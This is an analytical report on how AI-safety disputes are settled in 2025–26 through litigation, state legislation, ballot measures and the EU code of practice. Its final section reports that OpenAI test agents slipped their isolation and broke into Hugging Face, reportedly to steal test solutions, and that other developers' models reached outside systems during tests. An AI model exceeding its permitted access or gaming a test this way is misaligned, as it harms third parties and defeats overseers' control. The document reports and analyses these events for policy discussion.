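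A fixed delay on all rule changes would hold up stricter rules, which a company should adopt at once when it discovers a new danger. Stricter rules could apply immediately while weaker ones wait, but companies often change both in one document. In April 2025 OpenAI added safeguards against misaligned models used internally and stopped tracking persuasion. Anthropic added Risk Reports and removed its pledge to pause. The delay would therefore have to apply clause by clause, and someone other than the company would have to decide which clauses had become weaker.

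## Disputes decided by courts

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to change a contract with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department wanted the company to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude. In the same week, Anthropic rewrote its own safety framework, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. The government responded to the refusal by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and the whole defence industry. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. Neither court decided whether the two limits were sensible.

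### All lawful uses against two exclusions

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history of the case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

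In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. For example, if an agency could legally buy the location records of everyone in a city, it could use Claude to turn them into a file on each resident. A contract for all lawful uses would permit this unless a statute forbade it, while Anthropic's terms would forbid it even if it were legal.

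The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later described a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is accurate, the objection was reasonable, because no commander could plan an operation that depended on such a call. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions in its terms.

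Amodei and Michael exchanged draft clauses by email for three months. Meanwhile, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and gave a newspaper interview on the subject. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In January Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, and this order made it harder to grant one company an exception.

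### The ultimatum and the designation

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were contradictory because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to rely on and too important to do without.

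Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

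The government's reasons are in a four-page memo that Michael signed on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, after the designation had been signed, he sent Amodei revised contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

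Publicity seems to have hurt Anthropic here. Michael wrote in the memo that the risk had grown when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" during private talks. In most disputes over AI releases, critics use publicity against a developer, but here Anthropic used it against a customer that could retaliate. The talks continued, and Michael was still sending drafts afterwards, but the publicity gave officials a reason to punish the company.

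### Why two statutes produced two cases

Hegseth relied on two federal laws that define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes separate notices under each law. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under the older law start in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

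| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed after a 2010 report on attacks through foreign suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
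| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

The courts ruled differently from the start. Lin suspended the first designation and Trump's order in late March, but Michael replied that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of a court managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

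### The California ruling

Lin found in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. A company making this claim has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can then try to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Lin had unusually direct evidence, because Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's views when they announced the measures, and Michael had listed the company's dealings with the press among his reasons.

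Lin also found that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting. Michael's memo was based on the belief that the company could access Claude after delivering it. It could not, and by the summer the government had stopped claiming that it could. Mondaq quotes Lin as saying that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if asked.

Lin also concluded that Section 3252 did not support the designation. Congress wrote it to address covert sabotage, and nobody had explained why a company that openly argued over contract terms would sabotage its own product. The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing all business with Anthropic.

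The company lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier. In March, she had already written that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

The government's lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would a piece of hardware, according to the Associated Press's *Judge* (2026). If officials cannot check the product, they have to trust the supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a related objection for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military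 uses. Both arguments are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but they do not explain why a boot maker should have to stop using Claude.

### The Washington ruling

In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argued that the 2018 law requires malice. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law covers a supplier's influence over a product whatever the supplier's motive.

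By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic had since resolved. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

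Katsas located the risk in the training itself rather than in the secret back door described in Michael's memo. This danger is more plausible, because a developer that objects to a use may train its model to refuse it. But every developer trains and updates its models, and Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim and excused the lack of a hearing, reasoning that one would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had thought a hearing could have cleared up a basic mistake. The government later dropped its mistaken claim but kept the designation. This gives Katsas some support, but it also supports Anthropic's suspicion that the claim was never the real reason for the designation.

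Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at hostile states and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The law's phrase "any person" is broad, which supports Katsas's reading. But judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and here those items include sabotage and malicious functions, which supports Henderson's.

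### How both rulings can stand

Each court reviewed a different designation under a different law, and neither can overrule the other. The two readings of the laws are compatible, because a supplier could control a product without being an adversary who might subvert it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government "only had to win once". The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors supply for them. Defence contractors may still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, because Hegseth's wider boycott is no longer in effect.

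The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging the same officials' motives in the same week. They may have differed because Lin also judged the boycott of the whole company, which went much further than any security concern required and so looked more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit judged only the narrower exclusion, which officials could have wanted purely because of the contract terms.

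On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the panel or by all its active judges. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

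On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. No decision on the request appears to have become public by early December 2026.

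### What happened outside the courtrooms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but Sam Altman said the agreement also reflected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. The passages OpenAI published tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Within days, after public criticism, the company added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans.

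In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the agreed "safety layer" was "safety theater". If Altman described the agreement fairly, the Pentagon could accept the two limits as long as they did not go much beyond what the law already required. Some OpenAI employees joined Google employees in a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

The Pentagon kept using Claude, including to support operations in the Iran war, while it prepared to remove it. By September, according to Constantin, it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish that month. A presidential memo in June had required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or changing a model that troops depend on. This rule applied to every supplier and addressed the fear Michael expressed in his memo. One might have expected officials to try such a rule first.

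Other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. Amodei discussed the company's Mythos model with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to press reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying the model around that time. In June the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 through export controls, then settled with Anthropic privately while both lawsuits continued.

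On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of uses than the two exclusions in the court record. He also said the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities".

After nine months of litigation, neither side had changed its position on the safeguards. The Pentagon could still buy from OpenAI even if Anthropic won completely, and a complete victory for the Pentagon would keep Claude out of its systems without giving it an unrestricted version. Only the Defense Production Act might have done that, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it. Nobody had asked either court whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

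### Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding promises

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over a much older commitment. He argued that the company had accepted donations as a charity working for the benefit of humanity, then used what it built for private profit. His main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. He accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, of helping. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the value of the suit at $150 billion.

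The trial opened in April 2026. On 18 May a jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the first question on the verdict form was whether he had missed the legal deadline, and that jurors were to stop there if he had. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The jury was only advisory on claims of this kind, so the decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the verdict two days later.

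Lawsuits have deadlines because memories fade and people need to know when an old decision is safe from challenge. These deadlines are awkward when a company abandons a promise in stages. OpenAI, for example, moved towards profit in several steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor may be unable to show a breach at the first step, and may miss the deadline by waiting until the pattern is clear.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California did better than Musk on much the same question, because they obtained commitments from OpenAI without having to prove that it had betrayed its mission. Musk's trial produced no such commitments, although OpenAI cannot fairly treat the verdict as approval of its conduct.

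Musk said he would appeal. Because other claims were still open, he first needed a separate final judgment on the ones he had lost, which he requested on 19 May. The judge had not granted it by October, and he appears not to have appealed by early December. In the remaining claims, Musk and his company xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition through exclusive deals on technology and computing power, and of discouraging investors from backing rivals. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business.

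In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case. The talks are confidential, and the mediator has to tell her only whether they took place and whether they succeeded. The parties could therefore keep the terms of a settlement secret, even though the trial was public and concerned promises to humanity.

### What a ruling adds and what it costs

Litigation revealed documents that the Pentagon and Anthropic would probably never have published, including three months of negotiating emails and Michael's memo. Michael's message of 4 March makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur. Nothing comparable has come out of the private talks over export controls.

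Judges also have to give reasons, so a reader can see where Lin and Katsas disagree and decide who has the better argument. A private agreement states its terms, but usually not why the parties accepted them or which arguments failed.

Litigation is slow. Lin took 171 days from filing to final judgment and the D.C. Circuit took 200, while the export-control talks took 18. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The company was able to wait, and in November it went public at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, but a small supplier might have had to accept the clause long before a judge heard the case.

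A ruling can also leave the company that sued, and its competitors, in a weaker position than before. Lin's judgment does not bind other judges, but the D.C. Circuit hears every direct challenge under the 2018 law, so Katsas's reading will govern the next supplier's case unless the full court or the Supreme Court rejects it. Officials can also cite the appeals court's decision when they ask other developers to drop their limits on military use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Anthropic's private settlement over export controls, by contrast, set no precedent.

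## Disputes settled by writing a law

A legislature can write a new rule that applies to every developer, whereas the judges in the Pentagon case could only decide whether officials had used two existing statutes properly. Since 2024, critics of AI companies have asked several legislatures to write such rules. The companies then take part in the drafting, and the dispute shifts from whether they can be trusted to deadlines, definitions and fines. This bargaining is better documented than most private settlements because the parties write letters and legislators publish each draft.

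### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have needed a safety plan before training began, the ability to shut a model down, and an outside auditor. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

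If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a hypothetical model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fine would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat.

Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August. Bustamante, in a summary for a European legal database, attributes the changes to industry advice and notes that Wiener dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury.

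Six days later, two developers stated their positions in letters. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now halfway between the original and the version it had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic approved of tying a company's liability for a disaster to the quality of its safety plan. It still disliked the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

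OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It said it supported the aim of safe development but thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers out of California. It did not mention audits or liability. The argument may have been sincere, or OpenAI may have chosen it as the most respectable one available, since Congress was not close to passing a comparable law. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

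Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model as well as risky ones.

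### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, based on their report. Wiener's office said the bill would codify voluntary commitments that developers had already made.

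In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened the bill by adding yearly outside audits and requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down. The audits would start in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. They were still in the text on 20 August, when another committee analysed the bill's costs (California Legislature), but had been removed by 5 September.

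| Demand | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 in August 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has it | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | Dropped |
| Safety plan that the public can read | Required | Required | Required |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
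| Who can change which developers the law covers | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, on advice from a state department |
| Highest fine | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $10 million | $1 million |
| Cloud companies check customers who train large models | Required | No | No |

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts and said legislators had made them "to address opposition concerns", but did not say who had asked for which cut. The public record includes the letters and the bill texts but not the conversations that connect them.

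Some of the less noticeable changes matter as much as the audits. The July draft would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. The final text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time the warning is of little use. Legislators also removed property damage from the definition of loss of control, leaving only death and injury. OpenAI's agents caused no reported injuries when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that category would not have covered the attack, though another category, for models that deceive their developer, might have. Contractors also lost their whistleblower protection, including the outside testers who are most likely to see a developer's mistakes.

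### How the parties moved

Anthropic moved from cautious approval to open support when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last big round of cuts (Anthropic (2025)). It told the Assembly that the bill would formalise practices that it and many rivals already followed. In a letter the year before, it had called three things essential, including transparency and a hard incentive, such as liability, to make safety plans effective. It had warned that with transparency alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its plan but largely not for having a weak one, so Anthropic supported a bill that lacked most of the incentive it had called essential. It may have judged that the governor would not sign anything stronger.

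OpenAI stopped arguing that states should not regulate AI and instead asked California to accept other safety commitments in place of compliance with its own rules. Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on the company's behalf in August. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would do the first and was doing the second, so the proposal would have required almost nothing more of it. Legislators adopted a small part of the proposal, allowing California's Office of Emergency Services to recognise federal rules in place of the state's if they are at least as strict. They did not include the European code.

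Meta left most of the public arguing over SB 53 to trade associations. In August 2025 it set up a political fund to back California candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Three business groups, the state Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, offered to drop their opposition to SB 53 in exchange for further amendments. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, but did not get this. They also pointed out that the bill exempted small developers, even though Newsom's experts had warned against this and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for covering only the largest models.

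They had a point, because SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Its main duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it leaves out more of the small developers that Newsom said he was worried about. He still signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In his defense, a state department must now review the definitions every year. But it seems likelier that the burden on companies had mattered more to him than the threshold.

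Two of the groups behind SB 1047, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. In the second bill, they gave up the proposed power to stop a release and got a requirement that developers publish a plan and follow it. The Midas Project also supported SB 53, and five months later it made the first public complaint under it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its position again. In August 2026 it suggested that California amend SB 53, and it now backs "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national one (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*). One critic, Kimura, told Fortune (2026) that the cost of extra staff, monitoring and committees would give established companies a "moat" against newcomers. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom a year earlier against imposing duties meant for large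 developers on small ones. The proposal could make the largest developers safer and also make it harder for new companies to compete with them.

### New York's rewritten bill

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept several provisions that California was about to drop. The bill then awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision for half a year.

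New York has an unusual procedure for this situation, called chapter amendments. The governor and the legislative leaders agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes a second bill containing the changes. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that no law requires the legislature to pass the second bill, though it has never broken such an agreement. Governor Hochul has used the procedure on about one in seven bills. Legislators vote on the original bill in public, but a few people negotiate the changes, and the legislature votes on those only after they are settled.

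In December, Hochul's office proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). City & State (2025) describes an apparent stalemate, with the governor treating her proposal as her best offer, before the two sides agreed to start from California's law and strengthen it in a few places.

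| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers above California's computing and revenue thresholds |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Safety plan | Published before release | Published, but not necessarily before release |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
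| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office for AI |

The figures for the fines and the reporting period come from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature passed amendments early in 2026, with a Senate vote of 58 to 1, and she signed them on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

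The sponsors' weak position explains much of the result. If the talks had failed, Hochul could have vetoed the bill, so even a copy of SB 53 was better for the sponsors than no deal. They did well to keep the 72-hour deadline, a fifth of California's, and to get a new office.

The evidence of industry's role is decent but incomplete. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists for technology companies negotiated the changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that companies need uniform state laws. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says large technology firms spent millions on lobbying. No published document shows which company asked for which deletion.

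The argument for uniformity is sound, since a developer with two sets of incident rules will waste effort on both. But California could have achieved the same uniformity by adopting New York's fines. Companies that help soften the first state law can then ask every later state to match it, which makes the first negotiation worth far more to them than one state's market.

### The ballot as a threat

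Californians can also make law directly by collecting enough signatures to put a measure to the voters, which neither the governor nor the legislature can stop. A ballot measure is an obvious next step for a group whose bill has been vetoed. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have made companies show that companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, the bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on industry pressure. The group also filed a ballot measure.

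OpenAI answered with its own measure. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense wanted new bans on what children could use. Each text provided that if both passed, the one with more votes would prevail. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter child safety measure without persuading voters to reject it, by winning more votes for its own milder one.

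On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages and barred them from targeting advertising at children or sharing their data without a parent's consent (Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026)). Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* adds that independent auditors would have reported to the attorney general on the risks. Common Sense gave up a ban on phones in schools and, more importantly, a clause letting families sue AI companies. OpenAI planned to put at least $10 million into the measure, according to two unnamed people cited by MEXC.

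Other advocates were angry about both the deal's terms and how it was made. Common Sense had been part of a coalition working with Bauer-Kahan, but its chief executive, Jim Steyer, negotiated with OpenAI without the other members, LAist reported. More than two dozen organisations signed a letter asking OpenAI to dissolve its campaign committee and leave the subject to legislators. They argued that the measure defined harm too narrowly, limited enforcement and restricted families' claims, according to Decrypt. Accounts differ on whether the measure would have amended the state constitution or only ordinary law. The legislature could not have fixed a constitutional amendment later without going back to the voters. Bauer-Kahan was polite about the deal but told KQED that the legislature's role "remains unchanged" (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*).

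OpenAI dropped the measure before it reached the voters. On 12 February the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed the decision and promised to oppose any bill that copied the measure (Fairplay (2026)). The bargaining moved to the legislature, where Bauer-Kahan, whom the January deal had bypassed, became one of SB 1119's three authors. Supporters called the bill Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI over his suicide.

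In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) strongly supported the bill, listed independent audits among the provisions it liked, and described the measure it had abandoned as one of the bill's foundations. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, one of more than ten bills on children's online safety that he signed together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

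OpenAI did not get everything it wanted. In the same letter, it called memory of past conversations integral to a safe product for teenagers. But under the new law, companies must turn off lasting memory by default for children, with some leeway from age 16, and limit use to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings (National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*). Companies that break the law face significant civil liability, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

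Steyer had said in January that he would "pursue every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot" (Common Sense Media), and on this reading the measure achieved its purpose without a vote. This resembles Baron's credible threat, except that both sides were making one. I would not put too much weight on this reading, because legislators were also under pressure in the same direction from a teenager's death, his parents' lawsuit and a letter from 42 attorneys general.

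### Europe's code of practice

The European Union passed its AI Act before negotiating the details. Since 2 August 2025, the act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The act does not specify what these duties mean in practice, so the European Commission asked 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write a code of practice that developers could sign to show that they comply.

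Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society joined the process in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts between November and March and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find qualified evaluators. In California the public can read the full framework, apart from redactions, but in Europe the regulator gets it and the public may see only a summary.

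OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules overreach.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For signatories, it mainly checks whether they follow the code, and it can count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Meta has to show by its own means that it complies and can expect more questions. The same applies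 to xAI for the two chapters it rejected.

### What companies accept and what they resist

Every American negotiation over frontier models kept the duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents. The leading developers already published such plans, so these duties placed little extra burden on them and require their less careful rivals to do the same. Legislators in both states removed the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fine to a tenth of its original amount. The ballot deal dropped the families' right to sue.

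Opposition to outside checks has been inconsistent. Californian legislators dropped audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, but a year later OpenAI praised the audits in SB 1119, and most leading developers accepted outside evaluators in the European code. An auditor under SB 1119 examines and reports on a product but does not decide whether the company may release it. Companies seem to object much less to being checked than to needing permission for a release.

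Two other Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, take different approaches. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would give developers a defence against injury lawsuits if private bodies approved by the state had certified their models. Companies would accept outside certification, which they resist, in return for some relief from liability, which they also resist. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, in which case injured people would lose part of their claim and get little safety in exchange.

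Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and let anyone report their misconduct. That would make audits more trustworthy, but neither bill, as introduced, required developers to be audited.

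## Outside evaluators and joint pledges after the incidents of 2026

California's legislators had dropped mandatory audits from SB 53, so when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no outside auditor had a right to investigate what had gone wrong inside OpenAI. The company let a few outsiders in anyway. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements for longer visits, after negotiating privately over what the visitors could see and publish.

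### The attack and the first accounts of it

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but from 11 to 13 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

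The Decoder reported that OpenAI at first said the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to the test. Other developers soon admitted to incidents too. According to Axios, Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, through internet access they had by mistake rather than by escaping. On 28 July METR urged developers to log such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

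On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 colleagues sent Sam Altman a letter with three demands (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, including any concerns staff had raised about its tests, and not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing. They also told it to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), Bird complained that the company had played down the breach and been vague about it.

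Only a court could have made OpenAI stop the tests, but the demand for documents still had some legal force, because a company that destroys evidence after such a notice risks sanctions if a lawsuit follows. Six of the 15 states were among the eight that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October.

### Six days inside OpenAI

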